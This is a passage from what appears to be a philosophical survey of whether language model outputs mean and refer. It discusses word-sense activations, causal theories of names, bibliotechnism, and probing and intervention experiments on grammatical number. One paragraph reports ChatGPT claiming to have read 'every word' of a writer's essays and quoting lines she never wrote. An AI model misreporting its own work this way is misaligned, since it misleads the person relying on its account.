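| Llama-3.2-3B, words with two senses | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, words with two senses | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

If the models used the same vector for a word throughout, every distance would be 0. The claim is therefore false of activations, but not all of the distance reflects word sense. An activation can draw only on earlier tokens, so in the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", the activation at "bank" can't reflect the river. The sentences in a pair also tend to differ in topic and wording, while the reordered sentences contain the same words.

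A better comparison would include different sentences in which the word keeps the same sense. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the other half. They studied GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned set, and checked whether the word's strongest feature was the same in both sentences. When the senses differed, the strongest feature was generally more likely to differ in deeper layers. This finding alone isn't conclusive, because the same thing would happen if features became more specific to each sentence.

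Models can also tell a word's senses apart when asked. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) asked several models to compare uses of "bat" and of "bank". The models clearly separated the animal from the sports equipment, but they sometimes confused the noun "bank", a place that holds money, with the verb "bank", to deposit it. This suggests that they grouped uses by meaning rather than part of speech.

### Does separating two senses amount to intending one?

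An implicit intention must also affect what the speaker says. Scott and colleagues tested for effects on output by copying the activation for a word in one sentence to the same position in another. They counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the activation came from. About 95% matched in late layers, but this is close to guaranteed because a model turns a token's final activation directly into its prediction of the next token. The middle layers are more informative, with a match of 66% to 79% for words with unrelated senses, compared with 23% to 34% in early layers. The activation thus influences what the model writes next, although it may carry information about grammar and topic as well as sense.

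Sita's case is still different. Her thought about an animal comes before the word "bat" and causes her to say it, whereas the experiments examined words that were already in the text. When a model writes "bat", the relevant activation is the one that makes "bat" the next token. None of these experiments tested whether that activation distinguishes the animal from the baseball bat, so the model's activations might distinguish the two only after the word is on the page.

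Hattiangadi and Schoubye could also reply that two groups of activations for "bat" would show only that the model treats some uses of the word differently from others. They argue that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations, so nothing in the groups themselves would make one of them about animals. The word-sense evidence therefore removes one of their reasons for denying that models have implicit intentions, but it doesn't establish that models have them, which would require showing that an internal state is about something.

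### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they deny that words need such intentions to have meaning, even when people use them. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false whatever the contestant intended, so the contestant loses the point.

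This example tests the view better than Sita's does. Sita intended to talk about the animal and selected the word for it, so her case can't show which of these matters. The quiz contestant's sentence was produced by a thought about cats, but the conventions of English don't allow "rats" to express that thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant still had a general intention to speak English. But if that is enough, the meaning of "rats" on this occasion doesn't come from a specific intention about rats.

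Stone and Stojnić argue that a word's meaning depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and where that item came from. The "racket" used in tennis goes back to Arabic, while the "racket" that means noise comes from Middle English. They argue that training pushes a model's vectors for the two apart, because words like "serve" occur near one and words like "din" near the other. They take this separation as evidence that a model selects real words, whether or not it intends anything.

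They also argue that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. The parallel structure seems to make "her" refer to the person in the matching position, whatever the speaker intended.

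The rule is less helpful when a sentence has two acceptable structures. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz poked Stanley too, or that she poked Phil in response. Stone and Stojnić say that each structure determines who "him" refers to. But something must determine which structure the speaker produced, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

### Ersatz meaning

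People understand model outputs and learn from them, which is puzzling if the outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to look like a sentence. A reader might take the trail to be about a bat even if she knew how it got there. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent speaker of English had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that readers assign through such a pretense "ersatz meaning", and they think model outputs have only this kind.

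Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because an answer about baseball bats would be irrelevant and obviously false. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a reader who took it to mean a baseball bat wouldn't be misunderstanding the answer, since there is nothing to misunderstand, but would miss a chance to learn something true. They acknowledge that this leaves open how readers gain knowledge from the answer, since it isn't testimony if the chatbot asserts nothing.

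The pretense explains how readers arrive at an interpretation, but not why that interpretation is so often true. Reading ant trails as English would not be a reliable way to learn facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could explain the model's accuracy by appealing to the people who wrote the training text, but they deny that a model preserves those people's meanings as a photocopier preserves an author's.

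Stone and Stojnić object that criticism of chatbots also depends on meaning. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to assess her essays, it claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. People naturally complain that these claims were false, but a string without meaning can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say instead that the claims were false on their most natural interpretation. This kind of paraphrase may be correct even though Stone and Stojnić find it cumbersome.

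### Theories of language and theories of mind

Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that many discussions apply the wrong kind of theory to model outputs. Theories of mental content explain how a perception or a memory can be about something, and Grindrod agrees that a model trained only to predict tokens probably doesn't meet the conditions these theories set. But outputs consist of words, and theories of linguistic content explain how words have meaning. Unlike perceptions, words belong to a system that existed before any particular speaker used it. People may have needed intentions to establish a convention, but it doesn't follow that later users need them too.

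Grindrod first applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. On Evans's account, a community has a practice for using each name, which includes a shared body of information about the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers only take it in and use it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod proposes that models are consumers of every name they use. One piece of evidence is that models trained only on text do fairly well at identifying what kinds of things names refer to. For example, the task for "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" is to label the names as a person, a place and an organization.

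Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because one name can belong to several people. Grindrod leaves this requirement out, which brings back the problem of "bat". As a possible replacement, Grindrod cites Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes later in a conversation can determine what a word referred to. If a model's next sentence were "It is flapping its wings", then "bat" would have referred to the animal. But the proposal has trouble with Sita's case. Even if her listeners went on talking about a baseball bat, most people would presumably still judge that she had said something false about an animal.

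The other account comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning through function. People keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. The function of a statement is to give the hearer a true belief, which it does by corresponding to a state of affairs. A particular use of a word has its function because of the word's history, much as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping. For Grindrod, a use is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why that use occurred. This is true of a model's output, because training made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use each word, but not of the ant's trail, which is a coincidence.

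It is hard to say how much the function must explain. Grindrod thinks a very simple program, which chooses each word based only on the word before it, doesn't pass the test. Yet that program also reproduces patterns that exist because people found the words useful. Stone and Stojnić would count even the output of a mindless program that stitched together and paraphrased passages from other texts as meaningful. People who think model outputs are meaningful therefore disagree about how simple a system can be and still produce meaningful text.

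### What else could choose the meaning?

Leighton argues that such disputes are mostly about what meaning requires, since the parties largely agree about what models do. This is true of much of the dispute. Grindrod, Stone and Stojnić, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye all think that a string needs something beyond its shape to be meaningful, and none of them relies on models having Gricean intentions. But some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether models have distinct internal states for the two kinds of bat and whether such a state leads them to write "bat".

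Those facts matter to both sides because we can't always tell from a word's history alone which meaning it has. The training text contains "bat" with both of its histories and "boot" in both British and Canadian English. Someone who thinks that history is enough for meaning must still explain which history a particular output continues. Grindrod admits that words like "that" are especially difficult. Theories that do without intentions often rely on pointing, tone of voice or what people can see around them, and a text-based model has little or no access to these. Grindrod tentatively concludes that intentions may be one of several routes to meaning. For "boot", another route could be the user's question. If someone in London asks where to put the luggage, the answer "In the boot" seems to be about a car, even if the model didn't intend to speak British English.

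## Do a model's words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who is taking a logic class and has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts the news to a friend. The news is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, so Luke has referred to a man he knows almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on the same article might refer to Peano too.

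### How a name travels

Luke's text message is a problem for description theories of reference, which hold that a speaker associates a description with each name and that the name refers to whatever fits the description. *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) recounts that these theories prevailed until Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke criticized them in the 1960s and 1970s. The only description Luke has for "Peano" is "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete". That person is Gödel, so Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel, even though he is talking about Peano. Adding "and whom people at the time called Peano" to the description doesn't help, because both men could have gone by other names during their lives and received the names we use only later, and Luke would still be talking about Peano.

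In Kripke's account, a name refers to someone through the history of its use rather than through a description. Parents name a baby and talk about the baby to their friends, who use the name with other people, and so on. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if they can't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. The uses of the name only have to lead back to Feynman, even if nobody could retrace them.

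Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that a model receives only form. The strings in its training text have histories, and the history of "Peano" leads back to Peano whether or not the model has access to that history. An ant trail that happens to spell "Peano" has no such history. This reply doesn't answer all of the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn what words mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words refer. Luke can use "Peano" to refer to Peano without having learned who Peano was.

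Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with the world only through text messages on a screen. If Izzy came to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano. Isolation like Izzy's therefore wouldn't by itself stop a model from referring. On their view, whether a model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him, and they don't claim to have settled whether it does.

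### The aardvark

Kripke thought that to join the chain, a person learning a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. The emperor is still among the causes of the aardvark's name, because the owner would not have thought of it otherwise. A causal connection is therefore not enough for reference, and a theory must also distinguish continuing to use a name from reusing its sound.

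If inheriting a word's meaning requires an intention, models may not inherit it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the required intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference. An implicit intention to use words as one's community does would be enough, but they leave open whether a model could have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it could, so on their view models don't inherit reference from the people who wrote the training text. They point out that someone who learned "Peano" from a web page and later gave the name to a pet aardvark would have two concepts, one for the mathematician and one for the pet, and that the concept behind each use would determine which of them the word referred to.

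### Koch's substitute for the intention

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states but argues that they don't need to meet Kripke's requirement, because it serves to exclude cases like the aardvark and models can't produce such cases. People who have used the name "Obama" for years don't form a new intention each time they say it. They only need to avoid forming an intention to use it differently, and a system without intentions can't form one. Learning the name is more demanding, because something has to ensure that the learner will use it as others have. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in models, because developers build them to use words as the training text does.

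Koch extends the argument to words such as "water", "tiger", "money" and "point guard". In Kripke's simplified story, people introduce the word "gold" by pointing to some samples and applying it to anything made of the same substance. They then pass the word on as they would a name.

But chatbots do produce cases like the aardvark. If a user writes "My aardvark is called Napoleon. What should I feed him?", the model may answer that Napoleon needs ants and termites, and this isn't advice about the emperor. Koch could reply that the model is continuing the user's practice, since he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name's reference from a user's message, at least for the rest of that chat. But then the training text isn't the only source of reference, and something has to determine whether a given "Napoleon" continues the historians' practice or that of the aardvark's owner.

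### Green's objections and Koch's reply

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects to Koch's claim that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do. Models build vectors from statistics, and people don't appear to learn words that way. Models also can't do everything people do with words. Someone can look at a beach ball and call it red, or use words to apologize, and Koch doesn't assume that a model can do either. Green adds that people may have an implicit intention to refer even when they aren't thinking about it. If a speaker sincerely said she didn't intend to refer to anyone by "Obama", we would start to doubt that she had referred to the former president.

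Green also objects that Koch's argument covers only some words, since nobody could have introduced "not", "every" or "might" by pointing to a sample. To cover all words at once, Green uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and conforming to a certain grammar. Green could perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "The dog barks", without knowing what it means, as long as he was sensitive to the fact that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Since models have mastered grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

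In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that "the same way" meant that developers design models to imitate human use of language as closely as possible, by whatever mechanism. Koch argues that intentions matter for people because they can choose whether to keep using a name as others have, a choice models don't have. A speaker also doesn't need to see things or apologize in order to refer. Kripke's picture was meant to explain how people can refer to things they could never identify.

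Koch then argues that phatic acts require intentions too. A competent English speaker who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" hasn't uttered the word "go". If models have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts, and Green's account has the same problem as Koch's. Koch also invents the name "Buguhajorishka". If someone really had this name without Koch knowing, Koch's use of it wouldn't refer to that person, even though Koch knows English grammar perfectly well.

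This last example shows that grammar alone can't connect a name to its bearer. Green could answer that the invented word doesn't come from anyone's vocabulary, whereas a model's words do. But that answer relies on the word's history to explain its reference, so Green needs something like Kripke's chain after all. Koch's reply to Green also has a gap, because imitating how people use a name preserves its reference only if the imitation stays tied to the right bearer. That is a reasonable assumption for "Peano", but less so for a name that many people share.

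### The language or the designers

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp drops the requirement of an intention instead of looking for a substitute. Pepp distinguishes a "subjectivist" approach, on which words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them, from a "consumerist" approach, on which they get it from the language itself, whatever their users believe or intend. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the second. When a model writes "Peano", the word can refer because it already refers in the language. This view makes the aardvark case harder to deal with, because "Napoleon" doesn't refer to anyone's pet in the language at large.

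Wheeler agrees with Koch that models refer but thinks that Kripke's chains don't explain how. Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The count would be the same whatever the philosophers meant, and training likewise uses internet posts only as data about word sequences. Wheeler thinks reference comes from the model's design instead. A thermostat can truthfully display the temperature without intending anything, because someone designed it to do so. Similarly, developers designed ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and when the design succeeds, the names ChatGPT uses refer.

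The comparison with counting is imperfect because a count of "and" yields a number, whereas a model produces the words it was trained on. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works, on the grounds that the account repeats public documentation. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that it breaks posts into tokens and learns statistical patterns. Wheeler also prints another answer, in which ChatGPT wrote that its weights preserve "the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers", a claim closer to Koch's position than to Wheeler's.

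Wheeler's positive view has a further problem. He suggests that a model treats names more or less as descriptions, as the older theories did. If so, a model whose only information about Peano came from Luke's article would refer to Gödel by "Peano". Wheeler could say that the designers intended the model to use names as people do, which would make "Peano" refer to Peano. But this reply relies on the community's use of the name, the part of Kripke's picture that Koch wanted to keep.

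### Which Muhammad?

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) adapts a different causal theory, from Gareth Evans. Kripke's picture has trouble with names that change their reference without anyone intending it. "Santa Claus" goes back to an ancient saint, but today it names a fictional character. On Evans's theory, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it, even if much of that information is false. If nearly all the information a community associates with "Peano" comes from Peano's life and work, the name refers to Peano, despite a few mistakes.

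Evans was thinking of beliefs when he wrote about information. Cappelen and Dever argue that theories of reference shouldn't depend on features so specific to humans, and propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Koch suggests a similar adaptation, in which the information is statistical data about the words that surround a name.

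Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the proposal on the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. They say a model has a single vector for the name. Because the training text describes many Muhammads, there may be no dominant source, in which case the name refers to nobody. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, then a bank's chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

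The single vector is the weakest part of this objection. As with "bat", it is only the starting vector, so the relevant information could be what the model associates with "Muhammad" in a particular context, which would differ between a passage about boxing and one about medieval history. Green gives a similar answer for "Aristotle", which names both a philosopher and a shipping magnate. The name would refer to the philosopher in a sentence about the four causes and to the magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. If the context doesn't help, the name is ambiguous, as it sometimes is when people use it.

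Context within the training text doesn't help explain the reference to the bank's customer, though, because that text probably never mentioned him. His name and credit score reach the model through the prompt. Cappelen and Dever's principle covers only information from training, so it can't explain how the chatbot refers to him. But the principle doesn't rule out other ways of denoting things, and the natural addition is to count information in the prompt too. The customer himself, through the bank's records, is then the dominant source of the information about this Muhammad.

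Wheeler describes a similar case. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, where each receives automatic messages from Bank of America addressed to "Samuel". Each message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler explains this by the shared purposes of the bank and its customers, but those purposes can determine which Samuel is meant only because a record connects each message to one of the two men. What such a name refers to depends more on the recent history of the prompt than on the history of the training text.

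Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that having a dominant cause can't by itself make a vector a representation, since many effects represent nothing. Smoke, for example, doesn't represent fire merely because fire causes it. This is a serious problem if the vector itself must refer, but less serious if the claim is only about the words in the output, because people already have a practice of using those words to refer.

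### Libraries and photocopiers

Models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether these sentences, like single words, could inherit their meaning from the training text. They develop an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares models to cultural technologies such as libraries and printing presses, which pass on information without creating any. Their version, called bibliotechnism, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

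On this view, anything a model writes can have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because an agent produced it. A photocopy of the page has derivative meaning, even if the wind blew the page into a broken photocopier that copied it by accident. Lederman and Mahowald then consider a series of simple programs to see whether new sentences could also have derivative meaning.

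| Program | Do its names refer? | Do its sentences mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies long passages from the training text | Yes | Yes |
| Picks words at random from the training text | Yes | No |
| Picks each word using only the one or two before it | Yes | Short phrases may, but longer sentences probably don't |
| Takes a sentence and replaces its names with other names | Yes | Yes |

The program that picks random words might, very rarely, produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The words would be copies of meaningful words, but their arrangement would be accidental. The program that replaces names might turn the same sentence into "Plato was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think this sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has written it before. The program reliably preserves the grammar of the original, so the arrangement is not accidental.

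Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model must be causally sensitive to intelligibility, since preserving grammar isn't always enough and some grammatical sentences are nonsense. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it according to the conventions of English. As a rough test, they ask whether a model trained on intelligible text would produce intelligible text, and whether one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Language models pass, although Lederman and Mahowald say that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity. If they are right, a model's false statements don't threaten bibliotechnism, because a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

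Copying is easier to understand for names than for whole sentences. A photocopied sentence has the same meaning as the original, but the program that wrote about Plato took "Plato" from one text and the date from another, and no author had ever made the resulting claim. People also constantly combine old words into new sentences, whose meaning comes from the words and how they fit together. Bibliotechnism requires only that a model can combine words this way without intending anything.

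### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald don't fully accept the view they defend. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that figure and provide some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet criticizing the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did as asked, nobody in the training data had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so there was no earlier reference for the name to inherit.

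Their second example is even harder for bibliotechnism to explain. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe them. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text could have referred to them under any name.

A bibliotechnist has to find people elsewhere whose intentions could give the new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

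- **The people who gave feedback in post-training:** Coelho Mollo and Millière think this feedback is important for reference. But models without it also seem to write meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that such models could coin names well enough.
- **The developers:** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, thanks to its maker's general intention. But suppose one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
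- **The prompter:** Perhaps the user intends the new name to refer to whoever fits the text around it. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the model's answer would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader:** Cappelen and Dever suggest that a text can mean what would give its readers the most knowledge. But imagine a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day. Listeners could learn about the weather from it, yet the croak wouldn't be the English word.

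Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising of these for a bibliotechnist. They also offer a solution that gives up bibliotechnism. If models have beliefs, desires and intentions, they can introduce names as people do. Interpretationism could justify ascribing these states to models based on their behavior.

The objection to relying on the prompter's intention is less convincing than the others, because it depends on a judgment about an extremely unlikely event. Someone who thinks this intention matters could deny that the answer to a random prompt refers to anyone. Coining a name also doesn't require an entirely new source of reference. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do the same. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the facts in GPT-4's answer, and the words that state those facts, such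 as "Committee of Public Safety", would inherit their reference in the ordinary way.

However, those facts fit more than one person reasonably well. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also wrote against the monarchy, sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. If "Marion Starlight" definitely refers to Robespierre, the description on the page probably isn't the reason. Some internal state may have led the model to select these facts because they were facts about Robespierre. Finding such a state would help explain how the new name refers to him, but it would also mean that the state itself was about Robespierre, and a bibliotechnist doesn't need to attribute a state like that to a photocopier.

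### The same strings with different meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's ordinary sentences have even derived meaning. They imagine a language, English*, with the syntax of English but different meanings. Since training on the same strings in English* would have produced the same model, they conclude that the model is causally sensitive only to statistical properties that happen to accompany intelligibility, and not to intelligibility itself.

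Speakers of English* would hardly write the same text in practice, but the objection concerns only what would happen if meaning changed and everything else stayed the same. Lederman and Mahowald's test depends on whether the text is intelligible, and this change doesn't affect that. Readers of English* would understand both the training text and the model's output as well as we understand the real text. Making the training text unintelligible would require something like gibberish, which would also change the statistics.

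A photocopier also can't distinguish a page of English* from a page of English that looks exactly like it, so its copies of the two would be identical. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have the meaning of the original, so a process can preserve meaning without being able to detect differences in it. Luke couldn't detect them either. If everyone before him had used "Peano" for a different mathematician but had written the same article, Luke would have sent the same message, and it would have been about the other mathematician, as Kripke's picture predicts.

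Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which doesn't depend on English*. If understanding a text requires the reader's interpretation to match the producer's, nobody can understand a model's output, since the model has no interpretation to match. If it doesn't, a reader can interpret any string according to some possible language, and the output has only the ersatz meaning that readers pretend it has. But Lederman and Mahowald don't rely on intelligibility alone. They think the individual words get their meaning from the human text they came from, and intelligibility only makes the words meaningful in combination. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think only an intention can determine what the words mean, would need to show that this history can't.

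They argue more convincingly that a copier preserves meaning only if it doesn't change the text too much. A model changes it a great deal. This usually seems harmless, since "Peano" in a new sentence is still recognizably the name from the training text. It matters when the training text contains several practices of using the same word, because the model could combine what people wrote about one Muhammad with what they wrote about another. The resulting sentence may then have no single history from which to inherit its meaning.

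The English* example does show that inherited meaning would be at least partly outside a model's weights. Suppose two models have identical weights, but one was trained on English and the other on English*. If their words inherit meaning, the same sentence would mean different things depending on which model wrote it, and inspecting the weights could not reveal which meaning was right. An English speaker who unknowingly used the second model would misread every answer, even if the answers seemed to make sense.

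## When does an internal state represent something?

The answers to several earlier questions may depend on a model's internal states. When a model writes a sentence about a bat, an activation might determine which kind of bat the sentence is about. "Marion Starlight" might refer to Robespierre because of a state that was already about him. To assess either suggestion, we need to know what would make an activation about something.

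Researchers often start with an example from grammar. After "The key next to the cabinets", a model should continue with "is" to agree with "key", but the plural noun "cabinets" could mislead a model that relied only on the last few words. If the model gets the verb right, a natural assumption is that some internal state represents the subject as singular. The subject's grammatical number is a property of the sentence, not of any actual key, so we can ask what representation requires without first settling whether a model's states connect to the world.

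### Two uses of the word

Philosophers usually use "representation" to mean a state that can be right or wrong about something. For example, a state that represents a sentence's subject as singular is wrong if the subject is plural. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. This is useful for engineering, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, because researchers can compare and change a model's encodings without asking what any of them is about.

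The word "feature" causes similar confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a pattern inside a model and for the property it supposedly stands for. The pattern is a vehicle and the property is its content, so someone who reports finding a "plural feature" may have found a vehicle without showing that it represents plurality.

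*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists use "representation" and distinguishes three levels. At the loosest level, which is common in machine learning, a state represents anything it carries information about. At this level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the starting vectors for "The key next to the cabinets" represent the subject's grammatical number, because it follows from the words.

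At the next level, the information must be relevant to a goal or in a format that the rest of the system could use. The signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it before the object's identity is easy to read off. A model's starting vectors also need processing, since they don't mark which noun is the subject. At the strictest level, which many philosophers and some neuroscientists prefer, the system must actually use the information.

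Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits a different project. An engineer building a tool to read grammatical number from activations needs only usable information. Explaining why the model wrote "is" requires knowing which information the model used.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept into experiments on language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could misrepresent the property.

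### Reading the number off an activation

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe. They collect activations from one layer for many sentences, label each with the true number of its subject, and train a small classifier to predict the labels. They then test it on new sentences. A linear probe has the form

g(h) = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the activation, and W is a grid of learned weights that turns it into one score for each label. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores for singular and plural are s₁ and s₂, then

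P(singular | h) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a made-up activation with two is enough to show the method. Suppose the activation at the end of "The key next to the cabinets" is (3, 1), and the probe has learned to use the first number as the score for singular and the second as the score for plural. The probe then assigns singular a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. It predicts singular when the first number is larger and plural when the second is larger, so its boundary is the line where the two numbers are equal.

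The probe's success also puts a lower limit on how much information the activations carry:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the subject's number before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than the probe's expected loss, a measure of its error. An expected loss of 0.2 bits would therefore show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. This information is a property of the whole set of activations, so nobody could learn anything from (3, 1) without knowing how the activations for other sentences vary.

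A powerful probe can also succeed by memorizing which words go with which labels. To check for this, researchers train a control probe of the same kind on labels that ignore the property of interest. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control label depends on the last token before the verb, not on whether the subject is singular or plural. The difference between the two probes' scores, each on its own labels, is called selectivity. If the control probe does just as well, the real probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

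Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), probing gives only an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

### Moving the activation across the boundary

Harding's test for use is to reduce the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In the example, a researcher could move the activation from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which is on the boundary, so the probe gives each label a probability of 50%. If the model uses the information that the probe reads, it should now choose less reliably between "is" and "are". The researcher could also move the activation to its mirror image, (1, 3), where the probe gives "plural" a probability of 88%. The model should then write "The key next to the cabinets are".

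The intervention should leave other information unchanged. Suppose a second probe adds the same activation's two values and predicts past tense if the total is above 6. The total is 4 at all three points, so neither intervention affects tense. But a researcher could cross the boundary for grammatical number by moving to (3, 5), where the total is 8. If the model then wrote "were", it would be unclear what the change in grammatical number had contributed.

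Harding therefore requires the output to change in an expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If an intervention on grammatical number changes both probabilities to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using number. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not be evidence of this, even if it made the model worse at the task.

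Real methods meet these requirements only approximately. Iterative null space projection, for example, trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this until new probes fail. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues applied it to grammatical number in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. The model became worse at subject-verb agreement, which Millière and Buckner cite as strong evidence that it had used information about number. Harding is more cautious, because the method can also damage information about other properties whose directions overlap with those removed, and because a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the targeted property.

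Another method replaces the activation with one from a different prompt, as Zahedi and colleagues did with Russia and Japan. For the sentence about the key, the replacement could come from "The keys next to the cabinets". Harding objects that this method assumes the second activation represents its own sentence correctly, which an experiment on representation should not take for granted.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) tested the sentence about the key on real models. In each of six models, Schiffman looked for directions along which activations varied and which also affected the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In late layers, a single direction had most of the effect. When Schiffman flipped the activation along it, the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01, and the probability of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Under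 the same intervention, models writing longer texts produced "all men is created equal" and "artificial intelligence have". The second error shows that the direction also affected "have", although the search had used only forms of "be".

Schiffman also measured how often a model favored plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. Random choice would give 0.5. Keeping only this direction gave every model a score of at least 0.91, and flipping it gave every model a score of 0.10 or less. This is good evidence that the models use the direction. But removing it lowered the scores to 0.25 or less, which means the models tended to choose the wrong verb. If the removal had only erased information about the subject's number, the scores should have been near 0.5.

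A removal that has little effect is hard to interpret too. Schiffman gave the same models prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Flipping a small set of directions at the last word reversed the answer, but removing them left performance largely intact. The models probably carried the relevant information in more than one place. A state can therefore affect the output even if the model performs well without it.

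### Why correlation cannot explain mistakes

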